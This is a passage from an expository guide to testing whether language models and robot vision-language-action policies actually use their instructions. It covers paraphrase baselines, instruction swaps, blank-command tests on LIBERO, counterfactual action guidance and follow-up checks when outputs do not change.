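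The negative control was the same question with the patient made a year older. The larger model's answers didn't flip more often than after a paraphrase. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046). With five measures, one borderline result isn't surprising.

They then used simulations to compare the measures. Starting from the models' real probabilities of answering yes, they added random noise to represent a paraphrase and extra noise to represent an edit with an effect of its own. For moderate effects, divergences calculated for each prompt usually detected the edit, while flip rates and other measures based on final answers rarely detected it much more often than the 5% expected from false alarms. When 99 of 100 answers were yes, two of the answer-based measures never detected the edit. When the edit had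 no effect, the tests gave a false alarm 4.3% of the time on average.

The comparison is somewhat biased against flip rates. The simulation calculated divergences from exact probabilities but flip rates from only one sampled answer per prompt, which adds noise. The simulated edit also had no consistent direction, so the results are weak evidence of how well a compliance contrast would detect a shift toward one particular demand.

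### What carries over to instructions

Yang and colleagues studied edits to who a person is and how they write, mostly in cases where the model's output should stay the same. When a tester swaps an instruction, however, the output should change in a direction known beforehand. This test also needs a baseline, but some of the method has to be different.

If a paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning, it will change the output more than a neutral one would, and the edit will need a larger effect to stand out from that baseline. Yang and colleagues point out that this makes their tests conservative. A conservative bias audit is less likely to find that a model is biased, but a conservative test of instruction use is more likely to find that a model ignores the instruction, because the tester reads a missing effect as a failure. In either case, a null result means only that the edit's effect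 was indistinguishable from the paraphrase's.

The direction of a change matters more than its size for separating a response to meaning from a response to rewording. Suppose a swap raises the log-odds of the demanded answer by 1 on every question, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 on half the questions and lowers them by 1 on the other half. The changes are equally large, so comparing only their sizes can't distinguish the swap from the paraphrase. The average signed change does, because it is 1 for the swap and 0 for the paraphrase.

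This may have affected another of the paper's results. Yang and colleagues reanalysed DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes/no decisions about people described by age, race and gender. With the larger Llama model, changing a person's race from white to Black raised the log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average. Neither this nor any of the other 13 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase. But those tests ignored direction, so they can't rule out a consistent shift in one direction that is no larger than the variation caused by paraphrasing. Yang and colleagues did find such a shift when they used a signed regression on biographies.

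In the medical experiments, every patient description had its own paraphrase, so the quirks of particular wordings tended to average out. But an instruction such as "use one paragraph" is usually the same on every question. If the model responds oddly to the word "paragraph", it may do so every time. Adding more questions won't remove this problem, so the tester needs to try more wordings of the instruction.

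### Running the comparison

For an instruction, the procedure is:

1. Run the unchanged prompt at least twice to measure sampling noise.
2. Paraphrase the target instruction, changing about as many tokens as the swap will.
3. Swap the instruction for one with an incompatible demand.
4. Score every output for what the swap demands.
5. Compare the swap with the paraphrase question by question.

The first step is worthwhile even with sampling switched off. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a robot-control model twice from the same 500 starting positions. The model was deterministic in principle, but rounding in the hardware's arithmetic caused one run to succeed and the other to fail in 4% of cases.

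Suppose a tester asks an assistant 100 questions with the instruction "Use bullet points." The swap is "Use one paragraph.", which changes two of the three words. "Use bulleted lists." is a good paraphrase because it also changes two. The tester runs each version once and the original a second time, then counts the answers in each run that consist of one paragraph.

| Prompt | One-paragraph answers | Changed to a paragraph since the first run | Changed from a paragraph since the first run |
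|---|---|---|---|
| "Use bullet points." (first run) | 20 | – | – |
| "Use bullet points." (second run) | 22 | 8 | 6 |
| "Use bulleted lists." | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| "Use one paragraph." | 61 | 47 | 6 |

Repeating the prompt changed the layout of 14 answers, rewording it changed 24, and the swap changed 53. A tester who saw only the last figure would overestimate the effect of the demand. The net changes are more informative: 2 more paragraphs after the repeat, 8 after the rewording and 41 after the swap.

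To subtract the paraphrase baseline, let s be 1 when an answer is one paragraph and 0 when it isn't. For each question, the effect of the swap beyond that of the paraphrase is

(s_swap − s_original) − (s_paraphrase − s_original) = s_swap − s_paraphrase

The original cancels out, so the tester can compare the swap directly with the paraphrase. In this example, the difference is 61 − 28, or 33 percentage points. The tester still needs the original runs to measure the effect of rewording alone.

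The comparison should pair each question's answer under one prompt with its answer under the other. A paragraph suits some questions and a list suits others, and pairing keeps those differences from affecting the result. Suppose 40 questions got a paragraph after the swap but not after the paraphrase, and 7 did the reverse. McNemar's test uses only these 47 questions. If the two prompts were equally likely to produce a paragraph, each of the 47 would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a million tries.

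With several runs per question, the tester can calculate the share of one-paragraph answers for each question and prompt, then run a paired t-test on the differences between prompts. Yang and colleagues used a similar method for divergences. For each prompt, they subtracted the divergence caused by the paraphrase from the divergence caused by the edit, then tested whether the average difference was above zero.

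Even a result that would occur by chance only one time in a million shows only that two particular sentences have different effects. To show that the two demands have different effects, the tester needs several wordings of each. Suppose five requests for bullet points lead to paragraphs 15% to 30% of the time, and five requests for a paragraph do so 50% to 70% of the time. If the demand made no difference, the five requests for a paragraph would have the five highest rates with a probability of only 1 in 252, because there are 252 ways to divide ten wordings into two groups of five. With three wordings of each, the probability is 1 in 20, which is barely convincing. The effect of wording is a realistic concern, because Farajidizaji and Raina's three wordings of a reversed instruction gave very different results in one model.

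### When a paraphrase isn't neutral

The quality of the baseline depends on how well the paraphrases preserve the instruction's meaning. "Bullet points would be nice" is weaker than "use bullet points", and a reasonable assistant might treat it as optional. "Write a funny five-line poem" is a poor paraphrase of "write a limerick" because it leaves out the rhyme scheme. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), which analyses 132,000 prompt variants, associates steadier performance with explicit directions and field-specific terms. A paraphrase that softens a command or replaces a technical term may therefore change more than the wording.

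The kind of rewording matters too. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that changing the vocabulary, sentence structure or word forms of prompts for 120 tasks could improve the performance of five chat models. If so, a baseline that only substitutes synonyms may be a poor match for a swap that also rearranges the sentence.

Asking a language model to check the paraphrases isn't enough. In the robot study, Li and colleagues had one model write paraphrases and another confirm that they meant the same as the original instructions. One of the researchers then read 240 of the approved paraphrases and judged that 78 (32%) changed the task. Only one person made these judgments, and that person knew the study's hypotheses. The main estimates also held for the paraphrases that passed the human check. But if about a third of the paraphrases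 change the task, that is too many to ignore in a smaller test.

A simple check is to show two colleagues the original instruction and the paraphrase and ask whether they would do anything differently. This should happen before anyone runs the model, because a tester who sees the outputs first will be tempted to drop the paraphrases that changed the outputs most, assuming they also changed the meaning. Some of those paraphrases may have been neutral, and dropping them would make the baseline too low.

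The baseline also has to come from the same kind of task as the swap. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares questions that have objective answers with questions about beliefs, to separate general prompt noise from the instability of opinions. A model may give the same answer to every wording of a chemistry question but change its answer when a question about taxes is reworded. Its stability on chemistry wouldn't be a fair baseline for testing an instruction about political questions.

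### When the labels seem to matter more than the instruction

Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, report a result that seems to show that surface details affect models more than instructions do. They gave 20 instruction-tuned open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. They labelled the options with letters, numbers or Roman numerals, and told the models to respond with only the correct option's label. Average accuracy was 63% with numbers, 42% with letters and 33% with Roman numerals. The gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst label types averaged 30 percentage points.

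Deleting the instruction had a smaller effect. Among the 17 models tested this way, it lowered average accuracy by 1.9 points with numbers, 5.7 with letters and 10.8 with Roman numerals. The drop with letters wasn't statistically significant.

Lim and Lim describe the labels as semantically equivalent, and the options do mean the same thing under either set of labels. But "respond with only the letter" and "respond with only the number" require different outputs, so changing the labels is closer to a swap than to a paraphrase. The two prompts also aren't a minimal pair, because the labels change in the options as well as in the instruction.

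The outputs suggest that many of the models answered with a number by default. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, 99% of outputs were valid labels when the instruction asked for numbers, compared with 51% for letters and 44% for Roman numerals. When Lim and Lim also accepted numbers in the letter and Roman conditions, the count of models with more than 80% acceptable outputs rose from 7 to 13. The large gap in accuracy therefore comes partly from outputs that didn't change when the instruction did. Models that produced such outputs belong in the top right of the two-by-two table, although Lim and Lim present them as fragile. In the version published in 2026, they attribute part of the preference for numbers to how models split text into tokens and generate it.

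Some models also showed the opposite of the average pattern. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored between 68% and 71% with all three kinds of label, but its accuracy with Roman numerals fell by 42 points when the instruction was missing, so the instruction mattered far more than the kind of label. The average drop from deleting the instruction was smaller because some models scored close to zero with Roman numerals even when they had the instruction, and so had little accuracy to lose.

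Even the 42-point drop may not mean that the model chose worse answers. Lim and Lim marked an output correct only if it exactly matched the right label. Without the words "respond with only", a model might reply "I. Bladder" to a question about where urine collects, and score zero for a correct answer. The drop shows that the instruction affected the form of the reply, as intended, but not whether it affected which option the model chose.

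The study has other weaknesses. It used compressed versions of models that are now old, and at least one of its MMLU-Pro figures is wrong. The study reports 30% accuracy with letters for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model, although practically none of that model's outputs were valid letters.

### How much sensitivity comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring accounts for much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared the usual automatic scoring with a language model that judged whether each reply matched the correct answer. On a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the templates fell from 28 percentage points with the usual scoring to 0.5 with the judge.

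The usual scoring for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, without using a written reply. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) distinguishes methods that compare the option symbols, such as "A" and "B", from methods that compare the text of the options. If a new template makes the model less likely to begin with a bare letter, comparing symbols may record a different choice even though the model would have written out the same answer.

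Automatic scoring doesn't always cause the problem. When Hua and colleagues scored answers to mathematics problems with a program that recognised equivalent expressions, the scores varied about as little across templates as the judge's did.

Average accuracy can stay stable while results on individual questions change, as long as about as many answers improve as get worse. Human annotators checked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The replies were all correct or all incorrect for 73% of the questions and mixed for the other 27%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, 48% were mixed. These percentages count a change under any of the 12 templates, so they aren't the rate for a single paraphrase. They also leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, so the answers themselves may have varied more.

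In a test of instruction use, rigid scoring can mislead in either direction. If a paraphrase changes the form of the reply and the scorer counts this as a different answer, the baseline will be too high and a real response to the swap may go undetected. But a lenient judge is unsuitable for an instruction like "respond with only the letter", since it might accept "2" or a full sentence and miss the change the instruction asks for. With labelled options, it is better to score the option the model chose separately from the label it used. Reading about 20 of the outputs that changed after a paraphrase quickly shows whether the answers changed or only their form.

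Prompt sensitivity is still real. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) treats it as a well-documented property of models and cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) reports that prompt templates influence models' raw output scores more than the questions do. But Llama 2 is an old model, and in the medical experiments the larger models generally changed their answers less after a paraphrase than the smaller ones. A baseline from a published study could therefore be far too high or too low for the model under test, so the tester has to measure it again with the same questions and scorer.

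## Checking whether the context already gives the instruction away: robot policies

If one dirty plate sits beside a sink full of soapy water, a helpful guest may wash it without being asked. A request to wash the plate is a redundant instruction, because the scene already suggests washing it.

Robots are well suited to studying redundant instructions. *Vision-language-action models* turn camera images and a written command into movements of a robot arm. The command is the target instruction and the scene is most of the context, so a tester can easily change the command and keep the scene. The scene stays identical across attempts only at the start, because the camera images diverge as soon as the robot moves differently. The tester should therefore start every attempt from the same arrangement of objects and compare what the robot has done by the end.

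### Scenes that identify the task

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles things like bowls, groceries and a stove. Developers usually train a model, or *policy*, on demonstrations of these tasks and then test it on the same tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test scenes differ from the training scenes only by tiny shifts in where the objects start. A policy can therefore score above 90% largely by repeating movements it has memorised.

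LIBERO has four groups of ten tasks, called suites. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe how much the command adds in three of them:

- In Goal, all ten tasks start from the same scene. The robot may have to turn on the stove or put a bowl on it, and only the command says which.
- In Object, the robot has to pick up one item, such as a bottle of salad dressing, and put it in a basket. Each target comes with its own arrangement of other items, so the arrangement identifies the target.
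- In Spatial, every task is to put a bowl on a plate. The tasks differ only in where things start, so the command adds nothing that the camera doesn't show.

The fourth suite, Long, contains tasks with several steps. Xie and Alanwar didn't test it, but another study's results suggest that its scenes mostly reveal the task too.

The uncertainty that remains about the command once the policy has seen the scene is

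H(I | x) = −Σ p(I | x) log₂ p(I | x)

where the sum runs over the possible commands. In Goal, with ten equally common commands for one scene, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. In Object it is zero, because each arrangement appears with only one command. The command can't add more information about the right movements than this. A policy could therefore learn every training task in Object without using a single word.

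These probabilities describe the training data, so a person can't estimate them by looking at the scene. Someone who saw the groceries on the table couldn't tell that the robot should pick up the salad dressing unless they had watched the demonstrations, where this arrangement always goes with that command. A tester with access to the training data can count how many different commands accompany each starting scene. Without the data, the tester can run the policy with no command and see how often it still does the task.

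### Blank and nonsense commands

When Zhou and colleagues replaced the command about the salad dressing with "xxx" or a random string of letters, the robot picked up the bottle and moved it to the basket almost exactly as before. It also reached for the bottle's usual place after they removed the bottle. They describe these as qualitative observations and give no success rates.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a blank-command test after noticing that rewording the commands did surprisingly little harm. Across ten models, rewording lowered performance by an average of 25 percentage points. The researchers also tried six other kinds of change, such as moving the camera, and five of them lowered performance more. Some of the rewordings were hard to understand (one called a plate "the flat surface used for holding food"). The researchers wondered whether the models were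 good at language, were picking out keywords, or weren't using the commands much.

OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the open robot model OpenVLA, did about as well on Object without a command as with one. Fei and colleagues concluded that in practice it had come to map images to actions and ignore language. But when they replaced all the camera images with black frames, the models they tested almost never succeeded.

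*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the blank-command test on OpenVLA-OFT and on two models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | Command | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Normal | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Blank | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
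| π0 | Normal | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% |
| π0 | Blank | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |
| π0.5 | Normal | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| π0.5 | Blank | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |

OpenVLA-OFT's score barely fell on Object, but it lost almost all of its score on Goal, dropping to 10%. A robot that always did the same one of the ten Goal tasks would also score 10%. Fei and colleagues instead say in their preprint that the only large drop was on Long. That is probably a mistake, because Fang and colleagues found only a small drop on Long, and Xie and Alanwar describe Fei and colleagues' own results as a large loss on Goal.

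Fang and colleagues say that all three models keep high performance without language, but π0's average falls from 94.2% to 18.5%. It loses most of its success even on Object, where the scene identifies the task. This doesn't prove that π0 uses the content of the commands, because it may have learned to act only when it receives a command of a familiar form. Similarly, some language models did badly when Webson and Pavlick removed all added text from the prompt.

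### Why deletion isn't enough

OpenVLA-OFT's 98.2% on Object could mean that the policy ignores all commands, or that it uses them when it needs to and otherwise does the task that usually goes with the scene. Either kind of policy would pick up the salad dressing after a blank command, but only the second would pick up the tomato sauce when told to.

Fei and colleagues made such swaps on Object, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots usually kept picking up the original item.

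LIBERO-PRO compares a swap with a paraphrase. For one suite, probably Goal, the project's *LIBERO PRO Webpage* gives these average success rates:

| Model | Original command | Paraphrased command | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 98% | 98% | 0% |
| π0 | 92% | 93% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 97% | 0% |

Zhou and colleagues claim in their introduction that even small rewordings severely affect the models, but in their results section they report apparent stability, which fits these figures. They conclude that the stability comes largely from overfitting.

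The zeros are weaker evidence of ignored commands than they look. In the changed tasks, Zhou and colleagues used new goals and new sets of objects as well as new commands. A robot could also read the new command correctly and fail because it had never practised the movements. The table doesn't show whether the robots did the old task, tried the new one or did something else.

One of Zhou and colleagues' examples suggests that difficulty combining learned tasks was part of the problem. A policy could put a bowl on the stove or turn on the stove when told to, but failed when one command asked for both. The two single tasks appear to come from Goal, where every task starts from the same scene. If so, the policy must have used the commands to tell them apart.

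### Scoring the new task and the old one

For their benchmark LIBERO-CF, Fang and colleagues wrote 50 new commands that a robot could carry out in the existing LIBERO scenes. Some name objects that were only background during training, some name a different item from the usual one, some require several steps, and some involve objects that the models never saw in fine-tuning, the last stage of training.

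They scored each attempt against both the new command and the task from training. The *faithful* score counts attempts that follow the new command, and the *biased* score counts those that do the training task. This resembles sorting a language model's outputs into those that follow the swapped instruction and those that keep the default.

Each score has two versions. The *success rate* counts completed tasks, and the *grounding rate* counts attempts in which the gripper touches the right object, even if the robot then drops it. A robot that reaches for the tomato sauce and knocks it over has responded to the command, even though it failed the task.

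| Model | Touched the new target | Touched the old target | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT mostly kept doing the task from training. Its 0.4% success rate could also mean that it tried the new task and failed, but the 78.6% in the last column makes that unlikely for most attempts.

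π0 shows why the grounding rate is useful. On commands to fetch former background objects, it touched the right object in 70.9% of attempts but completed the task in only 34.4%. Much of its failure there came after it had reached the right object. In the same suite it touched the old target 37.1% of the time, so in some attempts it must have touched both.

A robot may touch an object without responding to the command, since its gripper can brush against one thing on its way to another. A tester can allow for this by counting how often the robot touches the same object when the command names something else. The difference between that rate and the rate when the command names the object is better evidence that the robot uses the command than the grounding rate alone.

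Fang and colleagues also recorded where π0.5 tried to grasp in 50 attempts under each of several commands. It nearly always reached for the old target when given the command from training, and mostly did so when given no command. When given a new command, its grasps were spread around both the new and old targets. The command therefore had some influence, though often not enough to change the outcome.

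### Taking away the old target

To measure how much the old target contributed to the failures, Fang and colleagues removed it from the scenes where the command named a former background object, and kept the commands the same. Averaged over the three models, the grounding rate rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and the success rate from 20.0% to 40.0%.

So the robots could do more of the new tasks than they had completed at first. With the old target gone, π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, π0's from 34.4% to 51.1%, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 1.1% to 14.4%. OpenVLA-OFT still failed most of the time. It may have lacked the skill or kept reaching for the empty spot, as the robot in Zhou and colleagues' example did.

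Removing an object also makes the task easier for a robot that ignores the command. A robot that grabs an object at random gets the right one a third of the time when there are three on the table, and half the time when there are two. The rise from 20% to 40% is therefore good evidence that the old target interfered, but not that the robots paid more attention to the command after it was removed.

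### One policy, two kinds of scene

LIBERO-CF has no counterpart to the Goal suite, so its low scores come mainly from scenes that revealed the task during training. A policy that fails there might still use commands in other scenes. Xie and Alanwar tested this by swapping commands in both Goal and Object. They put the robot in the starting scene of one task, gave it the command for another task possible in that scene, and recorded which task it completed first. The new commands came from the same suite, so the policy had usually trained on the instructed task. A failure is therefore less likely than in LIBERO-PRO to mean that the policy couldn't perform the task.

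The experiment included 21,350 attempts by OpenVLA-OFT. In Goal, the model completed the newly commanded task 97% of the time. In Object, it completed the new task 0% to 1% of the time and the scene's usual task 97% to 100% of the time.

These first results came from separate policies, one trained on each suite, so the Object policy might never have learned to use commands. Xie and Alanwar also tested a single OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all four suites. It followed 98% of the swapped commands in Goal and none in Object, so it had learned to use commands but did not use them in the Object scenes.

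OpenVLA-OFT ignores commands in the scenes where it never needed them during training, which rules out both simple explanations of the blank-command result. Its behaviour in Goal shows that it does use language there, so Fei and colleagues' description of it as a model that disregards language is too broad. In Object, it failed to follow the command when the command and the scene disagreed, so it doesn't follow commands there whenever it needs to.

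Xie and Alanwar also damaged the commands in stages. In Goal, when they swapped in another task's command, the policy completed that task at these rates:

| Version of the new command | Share of attempts that completed the new task |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 97% |
| Paraphrase | 97% |
| Only the content words | 74% |
| 30% of the words deleted | 67% |
| Random letters or nothing | 10–13% |

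In Goal, the swap works and the policy is stable under paraphrase, which is the combination most testers hope for. Without a readable command, the policy always turned on the stove or always put the bowl on it, so the 10–13% in the last row comes from trials where that happened to be the commanded task, not from following the command.

In Object, none of these versions made any difference, so a test with paraphrases alone would have given an excellent result in both suites.

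A drop in success after deleting an instruction doesn't prove that the instruction added information. All tasks in the Spatial suite have the same goal, so Xie and Alanwar had no valid swaps to make, but they could still replace the command with random letters or remove it. OpenVLA-OFT then succeeded in 61% to 64% of attempts. It succeeded almost always on some tasks and almost never on others, even though the scene already contained all the information in the command.

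### A policy that does neither task

π0.5 behaved differently in 5,400 further attempts. In Goal it resembled OpenVLA-OFT, obeying 97% of swapped commands. In Object it completed the commanded task 28% of the time, the scene's usual task 30% of the time, and neither task 42% of the time.

Xie and Alanwar interpret this to mean that the policy gives the redundant command some weight, but not enough to settle the conflict. That would explain why it so often finishes nothing, since a robot that moves partly towards one bottle and partly towards another may pick up neither.

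Some of the 42% could have another cause. Robots like this often memorise where an object stands, and the swapped instruction names an object that may not be where the robot learned to grasp it. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, success fell to zero for OpenVLA and π0 once an object had moved more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and π0.5 could handle moves of only up to about 0.4 units. π0.5 may therefore have reached for the right bottle in some of the failed attempts and missed. Xie and Alanwar recorded only completed tasks, whereas Fang and colleagues' grounding rate would have shown which object the gripper reached.

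If a policy fails after the instruction changes, an operator would probably care whether it completes neither task or completes the old one, because a robot that stops halfway is easier to notice than one that fetches the wrong thing.

The figures for π0.5 also depend on the version and the test. Fang and colleagues found that π0.5 completed the new task in 5.8% of attempts and the old one in 66.8% on the part of LIBERO-CF that asks for a different item. They used the official version trained on LIBERO, while Xie and Alanwar used another public version, and their commands may have differed. Neither pair of figures should be taken as a measure of how π0.5 responds to commands in general.

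### Is redundancy the cause?

Redundancy explains the difference between Goal and Object better than some alternatives do. For example, Fang and colleagues suggest that commands have little influence partly because a model receives only a few dozen pieces of text but hundreds or thousands of pieces of image. But the ratio of text to image should be about the same in Goal, where the policies follow nearly every command.

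Xie and Alanwar are still careful about claiming causation. They found that policies use commands less where commands add less information, but this is a correlation across three suites that also differ in other ways. The tasks in Goal require quite different movements, such as turning a knob or moving a bowl, while those in Object require much the same movement each time, towards a different item. It may be easier for a policy to learn which command goes with which movement than which word goes with which bottle.

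They tried to test the cause directly by making the commands in Goal redundant. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on the Goal demonstrations with a small coloured square in the corner of every image from the main camera. Each of the ten tasks had its own colour, so the square alone identified the task. If redundancy were enough to make a policy ignore the command, this one should have followed the square instead.

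When the square and the command indicated different tasks, the policy trained with squares still followed the command 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy trained without them. When the command was unreadable, the policy trained with squares did the square's task only 7% to 8% of the time, hardly more than the other policy's 3% to 6%.

Xie and Alanwar's explanation is that OpenVLA had already learned to use commands before this training. The commands were enough to fit the demonstrations, so the policy could fit them without learning what the squares meant. In Object, the policy may instead have started with an advantage in using images, because its image-processing part can already represent how the objects are arranged. This explanation is plausible, but they came to it after the experiment didn't show what they expected. They also made only one training run with squares and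 one without.

A similar explanation fits models that answer questions about pictures. Xie and Alanwar review studies in which these models neglect the image instead of the text, often because they can guess the answer from the question alone. If this explanation is right, which input a model neglects depends more on which one it didn't need during training than on whether the input is words or pictures.

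A good result in Goal does not show how the same policy will perform in Object, so a tester should run the swap in the scene or prompt where the operator will use the model.

### Amplifying the effect of the command

The comparison between a normal command and a blank one can also help to correct a policy. Fang and colleagues call their method *counterfactual action guidance*. At each step, it works out what the robot would do with the command and what it would do without it, then exaggerates the difference:

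a_guided = a_blank + ω (a_command − a_blank)

Here a_command and a_blank are the planned movements with and without the command, and ω sets the strength of the guidance. The robot moves as it normally would when ω is 1, and larger values give the command more influence.

Suppose the old target is on the left and the command names an object on the right. The policy would move the gripper 10 cm to the left without the command and 6 cm to the left with it, so the command shifts the movement 4 cm to the right. Guidance multiplies this shift by ω, so the gripper moves 4 cm to the left when ω is 1.5 and 2 cm to the right when ω is 3. If the command made no difference to the movement, changing ω would have no effect. Too much guidance also makes the robot clumsy. Fang and colleagues settled on 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT.

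To get the movement without a command, they either ran the same policy with a blank command, which needs no extra training, or trained a second policy that never receives commands, which takes about three hours on eight high-end processors for LIBERO. With either method, planning each short series of movements took about 130 milliseconds instead of 80.

The gains on LIBERO-CF were modest. The version without a second policy raised π0.5's success on new commands from 13.2% to 16.8%, and the version with one raised it to 21.7%. The best result for π0 was 10.4%, up from 9.6%, and the best for OpenVLA-OFT was 2.1%, up from 0.4%.

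Guidance was much better at stopping the old task than at achieving the new one. With a second policy, OpenVLA-OFT completed the old task in 41.0% of attempts instead of 78.6%, but this drop brought almost no additional successes at the new task. For π0.5, the success rate fell by 24.7 percentage points on the old task and rose by 8.5 on the new one. Scores for touching the new target improved more, from 30.8% to 46.3% for π0.5, so the remaining failures were probably due partly to a lack of skill.

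Fang and colleagues also tried hiding the command at random during fine-tuning, a common way to prepare image generators for a similar kind of guidance. π0.5's success on commands to fetch former background objects fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, and it completed the old task in 86.5% of attempts. Training the policy to work without commands seems to have made it rely even more on the scene.

Guidance helped more on a real robot arm. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and usually one demonstration of each of two other tasks. Averaged over the scenes, guidance raised the grounding rate by 9.4 percentage points and the success rate by 17.2.

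The other remedy is to make the command necessary during training by showing the robot different tasks in the same scene. Fang and colleagues tried this with four of the less practised tasks on the real arm, using ten attempts at each. Added up over the four tasks, the successes were:

| Demonstrations of each less practised task | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
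| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two extra demonstrations of each task helped more than guidance did, and combining the demonstrations with guidance worked best. The demonstrations taught the robot the movements as well as encouraging it to use the command, so better attention to language can't explain all of the improvement. Without these demonstrations, all 8 successes with guidance came from putting a cup on a plate, a task the robot could sometimes do already.

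## Working out why the output did not change

Suppose the tester changes "keep it short" to "write a full page" and the stain-removal assistant still answers in two sentences. Two sentences may be the model's default, whatever the instruction. But the operator may have capped replies at 50 words, the prompt may contain another instruction to be brief, or the model may have treated a request for a full page about one wine stain as a mistake. Each explanation has a follow-up test, and the tester should conclude that the model followed its default only after ruling out the others.

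| Possible explanation | Follow-up test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The score missed a change | Read the outputs, and compare probabilities if the model provides them | The outputs differ in what the instruction asked for |
| The model can't do what the instruction asks | Ask for the same thing in the easiest way possible | The model fails there too |
| The model worked out the instruction from the rest of the prompt | Swap the instruction, or remove the clues as well | The output follows the swap, or changes once the clues are gone |
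| Something else outweighed the instruction | Remove the competing material a little at a time | The model starts to follow the instruction |
| The model declined the request or took it for a mistake | Say that the request is deliberate and give a reason | The model starts to follow the instruction |

The output may stay the same because the model can't follow the new instruction. This is mainly a concern after a swap, since deleting an instruction doesn't give the model anything new to do. The model may also infer the original instruction from clues in the context, which is mainly a concern after a deletion.

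The first check is whether the instruction reached the model. A simple positive control is to put "answer in French" in the same place. If the reply is still in English, the software that assembles the prompt may be dropping that line. Text can also be lost when a prompt is longer than the model can read. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained small language models on records of psychology experiments, some longer than 44,000 tokens. Models that could read only 8,192 tokens at once lost 25% of the trials, and those limited to 4,096 lost 40%.

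### Reading the outputs

A score can stay the same while the rest of the reply changes. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) had seven models answer 100 school maths problems in the role of a strong or a weak student. The prompt described the weak student in detail, including careless errors, counting on fingers and giving up easily, and told the model to make realistic mistakes. A one-sentence description had made no difference in an early trial.

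Telling OpenAI's o1 to play a weak student changed how it wrote, but not its accuracy. It got 99% of the problems right both with no role and as the weak student, so accuracy alone doesn't show the effect. GPT-4o rated the contrast between each model's strong and weak students from 1 to 3, and o1 averaged 2.7. This scale is crude, but the scores agreed fairly well with human ratings (a correlation of 0.77). Models playing the weak student often made a mistake and then corrected it before the final answer, and o1 did this especially often.

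The prompt also did not specify how many final answers should be wrong. A weak student gets some problems right, so no particular accuracy would have shown that a model had followed the instruction.

Four of the seven models lost between 12 and 29 percentage points of accuracy when playing the weak student, and only o1 lost nothing. These results contradict the statement by Senthil Kumar and colleagues that most models lost less than 5% of their accuracy.

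### Checking that the model can do what was asked

A positive control for ability tests whether the model can produce the same kind of output under the most favourable conditions, with a short prompt, plain wording and room to reason. Suppose a model is told to add 75 and 48 in base 9 and answers 123. It may have ignored the base, or it may be unable to carry at nine instead of ten. GPT-4 got such sums wrong even with a few worked examples.

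An easier sum can separate these explanations, but only if its answer differs between the two bases. The sum 12 + 34 is no use because it is 46 in both. The sum 5 + 4 is 10 in base 9 and 9 in base 10. A model that gets both versions of this sum right uses the base when the arithmetic is easy, so its 123 on the longer sum probably means that it falls back on ordinary addition when the arithmetic is hard. The type of error also helps, since 133 is wrong in either base but looks more like a failed attempt at base 9 than 123 does.

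Base-9 sums are *counterfactual tasks*, which change a rule or fact that the model normally relies on. Senthil Kumar and colleagues mention others, such as a set of questions about what would follow if some fact were different. Their own task requires the model to set aside its usual competence rather than a piece of knowledge.

The results for Claude 3.5 show why a control is needed. Its accuracy fell from 99% with no role to 74% as the weak student. A further instruction to consider whether its reply suited the student's level and to revise it lowered accuracy to 27%, so the model could give many more wrong answers than it had at first. The same instruction lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 79% to 74% and left o1's at 99%, but this doesn't prove that those models were unable to do more, because the control may not have been easy enough.

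The ability can also disappear when the prompt gets longer. After Senthil Kumar and colleagues added the student's race to the description, Claude 3.5's accuracy with revision rose back to 88–91%, whichever race they named. So a tester whose model passes the easy control should put the rest of the context back one piece at a time. If the model stops following the instruction after a piece is added, that piece may be outweighing the instruction.

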